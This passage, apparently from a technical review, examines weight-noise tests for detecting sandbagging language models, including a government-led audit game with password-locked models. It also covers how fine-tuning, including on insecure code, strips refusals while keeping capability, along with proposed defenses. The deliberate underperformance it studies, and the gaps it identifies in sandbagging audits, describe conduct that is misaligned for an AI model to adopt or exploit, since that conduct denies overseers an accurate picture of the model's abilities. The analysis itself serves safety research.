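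Guessing also complicates the results of multiple-choice tests. With four choices per question, random answers score 25 percent on average. A model that picks wrong answers on purpose might score 10 percent, and noise that scrambled its choices would bring it up to 25. The ratio would then be 2.5, about the same as Mistral-7B's on WMDP, even though the noisy answers reflected no knowledge. The alarm would still be justified, since a model has to know many of the right answers to score so far below chance, but the noisy score would not show how much the model knows. GSM8K does not have this problem because the model has to produce a number, so the results for DeepSeek-7B and Mistral Large are stronger evidence of recovered ability.

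Taking the best of many noisy scores also raises the ratio, even when noise makes no difference to ability. Suppose a model always gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and any small change to its weights independently gives it a 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. Its noisy copies will score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the original model also scores 60, a single copy has an expected ratio of 1. The best of 50 copies will typically score about 67, for a ratio of 1.12. The best of 500 will typically score 69 or 70, for a ratio of about 1.16, which is close to the lowest ratio Tice and colleagues found for a sandbagging model.

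In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because many copies in a sweep have so much noise that they do worse. Most honest models in the study had ratios below 1.08. But a longer search inflates the ratio further. Tice and colleagues found that a sandbagging model's best score kept rising as they went from 1 to 100 seeds at a fixed noise scale. Some of this rise probably came from recovered ability, since the rise slowed as models approached their honest scores, but taking more draws also tends to raise the maximum.

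The simplest remedy is to pick the best copy on one set of questions, then score it on a different set. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, so any gain that remains is real, within the error of the second test.

### The audit of December 2025

The test did much worse in an audit led by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried it with low-rank noise on two password-locked models, Cedar and Oak, both derived from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They ran it after the main exercise, in which one team had to detect the sandbagging models that another team had built. By then they knew which models were sandbagging and on which tasks, an advantage a real auditor wouldn't have. The AI Security Institute's summary reported mixed success for the ten detection methods it tested.

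The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging, compared with 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but individual ratios varied so much that the ratio would be little help in judging a single case. Taylor and colleagues give the spreads as 0.116 and 0.076. If these are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normal, a random sandbagging case would have a higher ratio than a random honest one only about two times in three.

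The ratio reached about 1.25 for Cedar on two sets of reasoning and science questions. This is low compared with the results of Tice and colleagues, but there was little hidden ability to recover. In the main exercise, the password raised Cedar's score on the reasoning questions from 75 to 90 percent, a ratio of only 1.20. The hidden ability was larger on other tasks, such as a set of hacking challenges where the password raised Cedar's score from 31 to 58 percent, a ratio of 1.87. The average ratio of 1.094 therefore suggests that noise usually failed to reveal most of the hidden ability.

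Taylor and colleagues had first checked their version of the method on models prompted to sandbag, where the ratio was typically about 2, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain the low ratios for Cedar and Oak.

Noise also raised the scores of both models when the password was present, though often by a little less. To find out why, Taylor and colleagues compared each ratio with how far the model scored below the original Llama model on the same task. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.74), and the slope was similar with and without the password. Oak's score also rose on two benchmarks where nobody had meant it to sandbag. The ratio apparently rises with any shortfall, including ordinary under-elicitation, in which a model scores below its ability because nobody has found the right prompt or training for the task. A high ratio shows that a model can do better, but not that anyone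 intended the lower score.

The test is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could become than to one who wants to accuse a developer of cheating, because only the latter needs to know the cause. Even so, the low average ratio means that the test often misses abilities the model has.

Taylor and colleagues also mention mixed results from earlier noise experiments on password-locked models. These added noise to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, instead of its weights. On a password-locked math model, the noise did not improve performance when the model always chose its most probable token. With random sampling, the best of 100 noise vectors improved it slightly. The same kind of noise clearly improved the performance of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that was following an instruction to do arithmetic badly, at least when it had to answer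 without working through the steps.

Training a model to underperform, rather than instructing it to, does not by itself explain the failures. The two password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested were also trained to underperform, and they had ratios of 3.12 and 5.00.

### Ordinary models improve too

The audit showed noise improving models that had fallen short of their original ability. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that it can also improve ordinary pre-trained and instruction-tuned models. They measured how often this happens with a quantity they call solution density:

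δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m.

Here, s is the score on a task, ε is Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005, and m is the required gain. If 100 of 500 random neighbors score at least 5 points higher than the original, the estimated density for m = 5 is 0.2.

Solution density, the share of neighbors that match or beat the original model's score, rose steadily with size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, it rose from zero among the smallest model's 500 neighbors to 64 percent for the largest model. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 percent. These shares include ties, so the share of neighbors that beat the original may be lower. But the share that gained at least 5 points also rose with size.

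Gan and Isola then asked whether the same neighbors do well on every task. They ranked 500 neighbors on each of seven tasks and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Their measure, spectral discordance, is

D = 1 − (average correlation between two tasks).

D is 0 if the neighbors rank in the same order on all seven tasks. It is 1 if the rankings on different tasks are, on average, uncorrelated, and its maximum for seven tasks is 7/6. D increased with model size, which Gan and Isola take as evidence that the neighbors of large models are specialists, better at one task and worse at others.

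Chance could produce the same pattern, though. If all the neighbors had equal ability and their scores differed only by luck, their rankings would be uncorrelated and D would be close to 1. A high D shows that few neighbors are better at everything, but it is evidence of specialization only if each neighbor's strengths persist on new questions.

Gan and Isola built a method called RandOpt that uses these neighbors. It generates up to 5,000 noisy copies with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, scores each on 200 practice questions, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the Countdown score from 10.8 to 63.6 percent. The equivalent improvement ratio is 5.9, higher than all but one of the ratios that Tice and colleagues found for sandbagging models. The comparison is not quite fair because φ measures a single copy and RandOpt combines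 50. However, Gan and Isola found that the single best copy also improved substantially on the original in several math tasks.

These models could in principle have been sandbagging. Gan and Isola reject this explanation, mainly because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, from 31.3 to 59.3 percent on a set of competition math problems. OLMo's developers have published its training data and methods, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform.

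Some of the improvement came from better formatting. On GSM8K, a strict grader marks even a correct answer wrong if the model does not put it after the required symbol. Gan and Isola attributed 19.0 percentage points of Qwen2.5-3B's gain to correct answers that were now in the right format, and 12.3 points to questions that the original model had answered incorrectly. Losing marks for formatting is a clear case of under-elicitation, and noise can raise the score without showing that the model meant to hide an ability.

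This may also explain why Tice and colleagues' honest models improved so little. Most of their benchmarks were multiple-choice tests with one-letter answers, which leave less room for formatting errors. The highest honest ratio, 1.143, was on GSM8K. Their first assumption may hold for some benchmarks, but it does not hold in general for models that are doing their best. An evaluator using φ to detect sandbagging therefore needs to know how much comparable honest models gain on the same benchmark, although Tice and colleagues had suggested that the test did not need this comparison.

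### Whether the gains depend on the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced most of the gains and then got similar ones without changing the weights. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number per token and added the same numbers to the logits at every step of every question. A copy made this way might always be slightly more likely than the original to pick "so" and slightly less likely to pick "therefore". They generated many such copies, picked the best 50 on practice questions and had them vote, as RandOpt does.

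They also tried repeated sampling, in which the original model answers each question several times with some randomness and the most common answer is used. This method uses no noisy copies and no selection.

| Task (OLMo-3-7B-Instruct) | Original | Weight noise and vote | Random logit changes and vote | Repeated sampling and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
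| MATH-500 (competition math) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

The weight-noise column uses 5,000 copies, while the logit column uses only 1,000. When Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 copies and followed the original protocol, the methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each was significantly better on three of the other six.

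For strong models, most of the gain seems to come from producing varied answers and taking a vote among them. Choosing the best copies matters more for weaker models, whose typical answer is often wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached at most 34.3 percent on Countdown with repeated sampling and 37.4 percent with selected weight noise.

Selection can also favor noisy copies that score higher by repeating a common answer. On the chemistry task, weight noise raised the same small model's score to 24.9 percent, compared with at most 6.9 percent from repeated sampling. But the noisy copies gave the most common reaction type as their answer on 76 percent of questions, and always giving that answer would have scored 31.9 percent. An evaluator who looked only at the improvement could have mistaken it for hidden knowledge of chemistry.

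Dufour and colleagues offer a reason why noise in the weights and noise in the logits act alike. For small σ, the logits of the noisy model are approximately

ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε,

where J is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each logit. Small weight noise thus amounts to a shift in the logits, though one that varies with the input. At σ = 0.001, this formula predicted 89.7 percent of the cases in which noise changed the model's top choice of token. Its accuracy fell to 47.2 percent at σ = 0.004 and 25.3 percent at 0.006.

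This limits how much the reply can explain. The approximation is fairly good at the noise scales RandOpt uses, but it misses more than half the changes at 0.005, where Gan and Isola measured solution density. Density also counts neighbors individually, without voting. Dufour and colleagues accept that the nearby weights may have useful structure, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion weights, while the model with the densest neighborhood has 32 billion. Their result does show that RandOpt's high scores are not evidence of many hidden experts.

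### Checking the best neighbors on new questions

Finding out whether single neighbors are really better requires scoring the winners again. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, did this for 18 language models from seven families. For each noise scale, they generated 300 noisy copies and scored them on 32 GSM8K problems. They then tested the best 20 on 64 different problems. A copy counted as an expert only if its output was still fluent and it beat the original by at least 10 percentage points (at least seven more correct answers out of 64).

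They found experts for 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20 percent of the retested copies qualified, rising to 87 percent for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B. Lucky selection cannot explain rates that high, because the second set of problems played no part in choosing the copies. Noise therefore does improve some ordinary models, even without a vote.

The average of 20 percent is a share of the 20 best copies, not a solution density. If none of the other 280 copies would have qualified, it corresponds to about four in 300, or a little over 1 percent of neighbors. The search found no experts in six of the models. The 10-point requirement is much stricter than matching the original score, so these results are compatible with the large shares that Gan and Isola reported.

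Gröger and colleagues propose that the model already has the ability and that the noise happens to push it into a state where it uses that ability. As evidence, they trained one vector for each layer of a model and added the same vector to that layer's activations for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, within a tenth of a point of LoRA fine-tuning. If such a small push is enough, many honest models have considerable ability that a standard test doesn't show.

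Their account also predicts when random noise will fail to find experts. For nine behaviors, such as answering in French or copying the input, they measured how far they could rotate or rescale the trained push before it lost half its effect. Noise found experts more often for behaviors that tolerated larger changes. It found them in none of the least tolerant quarter of cases and in 17 percent of the most tolerant quarter. A model could therefore have an ability that training brings out easily but that random noise almost never will.

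### What an average over a neighborhood can hide

As with refusal, a mean can hide a few neighbors that are very different from the rest. Suppose the average score over a Gaussian cloud is 30 percent on a test of hazardous knowledge, but 5 percent of the neighbors score 80 and the others a little over 27. Someone with the weights could generate 59 random neighbors and have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one that scores 80. If only 1 percent of neighbors were that capable, they would need about 300 for the same chance.

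Finding a capable copy among the noisy ones requires a way to score them, but no gradients or training data. Someone who wants to misuse the model can keep only the best copy, so the average score across copies does not describe the model they would use. Averaging over several tasks hides even more, because a copy that gains on one task and loses on another can look unchanged.

An evaluator who tests for dangerous abilities should therefore report the best neighbors' scores as well as the mean, measuring those scores on fresh questions and comparing them with guessing. Finding no capable neighbor would not prove that the model lacks the ability. The results for Cedar and Oak suggest that a model can have an ability that most weight noise fails to reveal.

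## Why fine-tuning can break what random noise does not

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while moving its weights much less than harmless random noise does. Training concentrates its changes in the few directions that affect the model's answers, and random noise barely moves the weights along those few because it is spread over billions of directions. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of direction by moving weights the same distance along random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions.

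### A plateau, a cliff and something between

Along a random direction, each score stays on a plateau and then drops. To find a worst-case direction, Chen and colleagues looked for the vector δ that does the most damage:

maximize L(θ + αδ) over all δ with ‖δ‖² = d.

Here L is the benchmark score, reversed so that higher is worse, and α sets how far the weights move. The condition on δ makes it as long as a typical standard Gaussian noise vector, so the same α moves the weights equally far in both experiments.

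The search starts from a trial direction and computes which small change to it would raise L fastest. It makes that change, rescales the result to the required length, and repeats. A score made of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the search has to use a smooth substitute, such as the model's loss on correct answers.

Every ability dropped sharply and was already at its worst by the smallest move in the plot, so the plot does not show how small a move is enough to cause the drop. If the plot used steps of 0.0005, like the paper's list of scores under random noise, the smallest move in a model with 7 billion weights already had a length of about 42.

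A model that has lost every ability is of little use to an attacker. Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples wants it to stop refusing but stay capable. Each training step makes compliant answers more likely, and nothing in the training rewards the model for getting worse at math or programming.

To examine fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues took the difference between the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after training, stretched it to the common length, and scored the model at points along that line. They did this for three kinds of training data:

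- For data similar to the original training data, they used a version of the model that its own developer had trained further. The curves looked much like those for random noise.
- For Alpaca, the ordinary instruction dataset, the basin was narrower and its sides were steeper.
- For harmful data from AdvBench, refusals collapsed quickly, while general knowledge, math and programming held up.

In the last result, harmful fine-tuning moved the weights in a direction that was bad only for refusal. This does not fit the paper's summary, which describes such fine-tuning as moving the weights in nearly the worst direction and degrading the model's capabilities.

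These curves also extend far beyond the models that training produced. The AdvBench run moved the weights by only 0.071, so a first step of 42 would be almost 600 times as far. The curves show the effect of continuing in a straight line, which may differ from the damage done by the training itself. The first case is also a single model, whose developer had good reason to preserve the refusals.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

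Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained an aligned model to write code with hidden security flaws. It then gave hostile and dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. A control model, trained on secure answers to the same coding requests, stayed aligned.

Chen and colleagues computed the gradient for each of these two datasets at the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and moved the weights along it. Refusals failed much sooner along the insecure-code gradient than along the secure one, while general knowledge lasted about equally long on both. Over part of the insecure-code line, the model therefore keeps its knowledge but loses its refusals, which would explain how a model can become misaligned without becoming less capable.

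It does not explain why training on flawed code should push a model toward that region. The test also measured refusals of harmful requests, whereas the puzzling symptom of emergent misalignment is hostility in reply to harmless questions. And a gradient at the starting weights gives only the direction of the first training step, and later steps may go in a different direction.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looks for the cause in the model's activations. It identifies a small set of activation directions and removes them at every step of fine-tuning. This prevented broad misalignment, with a rate of 0.0 percent in one variant. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent, almost the same as with no intervention. Adding the identified directions to an untouched model made it misaligned. The control is not perfect, because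 the random directions may have carried less of the model's normal activity.

Applying the same removal to the weight gradients had no effect. One likely reason is that existing weights feed into these activation directions, so training can increase activation along them by changing the outputs of earlier layers. If many weight changes can produce the same behavior, blocking one set of them will not prevent it.

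### AsFT and the alignment direction

*AsFT*, published in June 2025, starts from a direction that anyone with two versions of a model can compute:

d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned.

The unaligned version is usually the base model, before it learned to refuse. The paper also reports fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmful data to get a harmful direction, then measuring safety on the plane containing that direction and the alignment direction. The model stayed safe over a long range along the alignment direction but only a short range along the harmful one. The paper calls this long, thin region a narrow safety basin. Its definition requires the long side to be much longer than the short side but sets no ratio.

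The long side must end somewhere, because moving backward by the full difference between the two versions leads to the base model, which has had no safety training.

Almost every direction in weight space is nearly orthogonal to the alignment direction, including random noise, which models tolerate well. Orthogonality therefore cannot be what makes an update harmful, although AsFT treats movement orthogonal to the alignment direction as the danger. As evidence, AsFT reports an average cosine of 0.00063 between the alignment direction and harmful updates, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But two random directions in 7 billion dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.00001. A value of 0.0085 is typical of vectors with around 9,000 entries, so the paper probably averaged over much smaller pieces of the model.

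The method adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ‖part of the update orthogonal to d_aligned‖².

If the alignment direction is a single line through weight space, AsFT's penalty covers every dimension but one, so it is almost a penalty on any change to the weights. But small updates probably don't fully explain its success. Lisa, another defense that limits how far the weights drift, had an average harmful score of 14.5 percent in the same tests, compared with 4.1 percent for AsFT.

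The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, some of them harmful. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to new malicious requests. Safe LoRA is an earlier method that corrects the update after training.

| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
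| 15% | 24.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

AsFT clearly beat plain fine-tuning, and its average accuracy on the task was no lower (83.8 percent, against 83.3). Its average lead over Safe LoRA comes entirely from the last row, but Safe LoRA was also less accurate, at 81.0 percent.

Bach and colleagues looked for movement from the aligned weights back toward the pre-trained ones. They compared training examples using only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the model they examined. In the final layer, examples with large gradients pushed the weights back somewhat more than examples with medium gradients, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but there was no difference in the middle layers. Training on the large-gradient examples still brought the model's output probabilities closer to those of the pre-trained model, so a model can apparently return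 to its old behavior without its weights retracing the path they took during alignment.

### How curvature can bend an update

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, published in February 2026, offers a theory of why training on harmless data can break refusals. This effect is surprising if only a few directions in weight space matter for safety, because an update for an unrelated task should then miss nearly all of them.

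The theory measures safety by the average log probability that a model gives to ideal responses. It assumes that the aligned model is already at its best on this measure, so a small move has no first-order effect. For a weight change Δ, the damage is then approximately

damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. F describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction.

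This formula accounts for the mildness of random noise, which puts almost none of its length into any small set of directions.

Fine-tuning is different because its direction changes as it goes. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The theory requires three conditions:

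- **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all the curvature in F lies in a small subspace M.
- **Initial orthogonality:** g has almost no component in M.
- **Curvature coupling:** Hg does have a component in M. Its strength, weighted by F, is at least γ.

After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

Δ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³.

The −tg term stays almost entirely outside M, but the term in Hg enters it, so movement inside M grows as t². Damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, with a leading term of at least γ²t⁴/8.

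An example with two weights shows how this happens. Let x be a weight that the new task needs and y one that safety depends on, both starting at zero, with a fine-tuning loss of −x + xy. The gradient starts at (−1, 0), so the first update raises x and leaves y unchanged, and someone who checked only that update would see no threat to safety. But the gradient with respect to y equals x, so as x grows, training pushes y down. After time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. If the damage to safety is 50y², it is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, sixteen times as much for twice the training.

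### What the theory leaves unproved

The paper calls the damage structurally inevitable, but that conclusion follows only if all three conditions hold. Curvature coupling is the hardest to check, and the paper describes the necessary second-derivative calculations as requiring too much computation. The theory also treats training as a smooth path rather than separate steps, and it covers only the early part of that path. Even a slight initial overlap with M adds a term proportional to t, which can hide the t² drift at first.

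The proof of the fourth-power law has a gap as well. Approximating the damage by its curvature term leaves an error of order t³, which can be larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The lower bound can therefore be negative in the early period that the law describes. The two-weight example avoids this because its damage formula has no higher-order terms, but a real network's formula may have them.

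The paper also concludes that defenses based on removing the sensitive part of an update will fail. But in the two-weight example, removing the y part of every update would keep y at zero. Such a defense can fail if M rotates as the weights move, because its list of sensitive directions goes out of date. An appendix shows that the drift result still holds under limited rotation, but not that rotation defeats a defense that recalculates M during training.

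The experiments test other parts of the theory. To check low-rank sensitivity, the researchers computed a model's gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and used the results to estimate F. A few directions accounted for most of the curvature. Some of that concentration is unavoidable, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score by applying the curvature formula to the compressed weight change. The harmfulness ratings below run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

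| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to do damage | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, overlap scores were generally higher for the dangerous datasets. The exception was the set of Alpaca examples chosen to do damage, which scored much like the harmless data. A warning would be most useful for this set, since nothing in its text looks harmful. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The score also depends on the weight change, so it can only be calculated after fine-tuning.

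None of these experiments tested whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time. A high overlap score also doesn't show that curvature bent the update into M, because an update that headed into M from its first step would score high too. The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness rating was 1.11 before LoRA training on math problems and 1.10 after.

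### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

A defense that protects certain weights or directions works best if safety depends on them and new tasks do not. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes that such a clean separation exists. It cites earlier work that found small sets of weights whose removal weakened refusals, but freezing those weights during fine-tuning was not enough to keep the model safe.

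Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, measured how much freezing weights helps. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task and averaged its scores over four kinds of attack, where lower scores mean safer behavior. With nothing frozen, the average was 53.8. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10, 30 and 50 percent of the weights lowered it to 34.0, 21.4 and 18.4, respectively.

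Kim and colleagues then recorded the activations entering each layer while the model processed harmful prompts and refusals, and found the directions in which those activations varied most. They rewrote each weight matrix in coordinates based on those directions and froze the 10 percent of the new coordinates that mattered most for safety. The score fell to 14.7, a better result than freezing half the weights in the original coordinates, though the protection was still incomplete. Safety therefore seems to be spread over many individual weights but more concentrated in certain combinations of them.

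These findings are compatible with a low-rank F, since a few directions can account for most of a model's sensitivity even if ordinary tasks use the same directions. But such an overlap would weaken the case for curvature as the main cause, because an update could enter the sensitive directions from the start, without curvature turning it toward them.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea that harmless data breaks refusals because some examples have gradients that conflict with safety. For Llama-3.1-8B with no extra safety training, fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples led to a 76.2 percent attack success rate. Using the 100 examples with the least conflict, by one ranking method, still led to 52.7 percent. Avoiding conflicting examples reduced the damage but left most of it, as one would expect if updates can drift into sensitive directions later, or if low-conflict examples still overlap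 with safety.

Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training lowered the largest safety curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers, which complicates the view that aligned models sit in a sharp, fragile spot. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised that curvature 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, while the corresponding curvature for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that this part of the network, which helps turn the model's internal state into a refusal, has become fragile.

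The change in curvature could also be an effect of refusals becoming less probable, rather than the cause. The curvature estimate uses gradients on refusals from the safety training data. A model that already gives those refusals a probability near 1 has gradients near zero, so its curvature will look low. If fine-tuning makes the refusals less probable for any reason, the gradients grow and the estimated curvature rises.

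Fine-tuning does not seem to erase what the model learned about harmful requests. After the 100-example fine-tuning, just 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that models that have lost their alignment relearn it much faster than they first learned it. The paper explains both the loss and the recovery by comparing the fine-tuning data with the model's own aligned and non-aligned answers, without relying on a special subspace of weights.

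### Is random noise an upper bound on the damage?

Chen and colleagues conjecture that harmless fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise. They reason that fine-tuning, unlike noise, is meant to improve a model, so it should damage existing abilities less. If that were true, an evaluator could use random tests, which take little compute, to limit the risk from a whole class of future updates.

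One step in the reasoning is weak because fine-tuning improves only what its loss measures. An ordinary instruction dataset contains few harmful requests, so training on it does little to preserve refusals. The paper's own Alpaca curve was narrower than the curve for random noise. Chen and colleagues can exclude that case because they call fine-tuning benign only when the data resembles the original training data. But most developers fine-tune because their data is different, and they usually cannot inspect the original data to compare.

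The conjecture also fails at equal distances in the paper's own experiments with a small GPT-2 model of 127 million weights. The researchers measured the model's loss on its original kind of text after adding noise to the weights or fine-tuning the model on C4, a collection of web pages. Using the distances as labeled in the results table, noise of length 56 raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning that moved the weights by only 0.56, a hundredth as far, raised it to 3.51, an increase more than twenty times as large.

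Even the weaker claim, that models which tolerate more noise are also damaged less by fine-tuning, has a clear exception, though the paper calls this correspondence strict. A model trained with mild random noise in its activations had a loss of 4.97 under the strongest weight noise, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary model. After the longest fine-tuning move on C4, however, its loss was 10.42, compared with 8.53 for the ordinary model. Training for noise tolerance may still be useful, but that tolerance does not give an upper bound on the damage from fine-tuning.

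### Reading safety alongside capability

A higher harmfulness score after fine-tuning can also mean that the model has stopped answering coherently. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion weights with LoRA on five harmless datasets. They tracked task accuracy, fluency and answers to 1,840 safety questions through five passes over the data.

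Some Qwen models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began answering the safety questions with a single letter or word. The automatic judge labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Results also depended on the choice of safety questions and on whether the judge scored harmful content or compliance.

On the tasks with checkable answers, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, and the 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model was more harmful on average. This pattern is compatible with a theory of early damage, but it is evidence against assuming that the damage keeps growing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose their training settings by performance on the intended task, as a developer would, and then measure safety.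 Otherwise, they may test a model that nobody would have deployed, such as one stopped after the first pass.

The same check changes the interpretation of Guo and colleagues' results. They describe the loss of general ability after fine-tuning on 100 examples as mild, but when all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B were trained, its MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. After 5,000 examples, the score was 28.0 percent, just above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and attack success was 71.2 percent. With LoRA, training on 5,000 examples raised attack success from 6.2 to 44.8 percent and left the MMLU score at 65.3 percent. That smaller increase in attack success is better evidence of a specific loss of safety, because the model kept most of its general ability.

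## Training a model to sit in a flat region

A developer who is still training a model can look for weights around which the training loss rises slowly. Sharpness is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from θ, and a region of low sharpness is called flat.

In *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a network in a flat region should do better on new data, because its weights can be specified less precisely, which makes it a simpler model. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, when they found that training on large batches of examples tended to end in sharper minima than training on small batches, and gave worse results on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of a network with noisy weights, gave researchers a theoretical reason to seek flat regions. In 2020, Foret and colleagues made flatness a training objective with sharpness-aware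 minimization (SAM).

All of these researchers sought tolerance of changes to the weights as a way to improve generalization, meaning performance on data outside the training set. Someone who expects others to round or fine-tune a model's weights wants that tolerance for its own sake.

### How SAM works

Ordinary training minimizes the loss L at a single point. SAM minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of that point:

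minimize over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the true maximum at every training step would take far too long, so SAM approximates it. Close to θ, the loss is roughly L(θ) + gᵀε, where g is the gradient, and this is largest when ε points along g. Each step then has two parts:

1. Compute the gradient g at θ and move uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that new point, return to θ, and use this second gradient for an ordinary training step.

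SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia et al., 2025) shows that substituting the uphill step into the loss gives approximately L(θ) + ρ‖g‖, so SAM favors weights where the gradient is small and stays small nearby. A single uphill step searches the ball only roughly, so SAM doesn't guarantee that the loss stays low everywhere in it.

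### Average and worst-case sharpness

The matrix of second derivatives, H, which the previous section used for the fine-tuning loss, is called the Hessian. Here it describes the training loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. For a small perturbation ε,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε + ½εᵀHε.

If ε is Gaussian noise of scale σ, the gradient term averages to zero. So do the products of different entries of ε, while the square of each entry averages σ². What remains is

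average rise ≈ (σ²/2) × trace of H.

For the worst case, suppose that θ is a minimum, so g is zero. The most damaging perturbation of length ρ lies entirely along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and

worst rise ≈ (ρ²/2) × λ_max.

Consider a model with a million weights, one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999,999 eigenvalues of 0.001. The trace is almost exactly 2,000. With σ = 0.001, the average rise is 0.001. With ρ = 1, the worst rise is 500, although a noise vector of that scale also has a length of about 1. (No language model would really reach 500, since guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. The quadratic formula breaks down long before that, but it still implies that a move of just 0.045 along the sharp direction raises the loss by about 1.)

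Half of the trace in this example comes from the one sharp direction and half from all the others. Lowering the large eigenvalue from 1,000 to 1 would halve the average rise and cut the worst rise from 500 to 0.5. Flattening the other 999,999 directions completely would also halve the average rise but leave the worst rise at 500, so a test with random noise could not be used to distinguish the two resulting models.

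Fine-tuning usually falls between the two cases. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the rise in the original loss after an update Δ as

rise ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖².

Here κ is the curvature in the direction of the update. In the example it averages 0.002 over random directions but can be as high as 1,000.

SAM's formula describes a worst case, but which measure of sharpness it reduces in practice depends on how many examples go into each gradient. Watts and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that SAM reduces the trace when it uses one example at a time and the largest eigenvalue when it uses the whole dataset. They used small batches, so they expected SAM to reduce mainly the trace, the average-case measure.

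### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues pointed out that a network's sharpness can change while its answers stay exactly the same. A network with two positive weights is enough to show this. Let

f(x) = b × max(0, ax).

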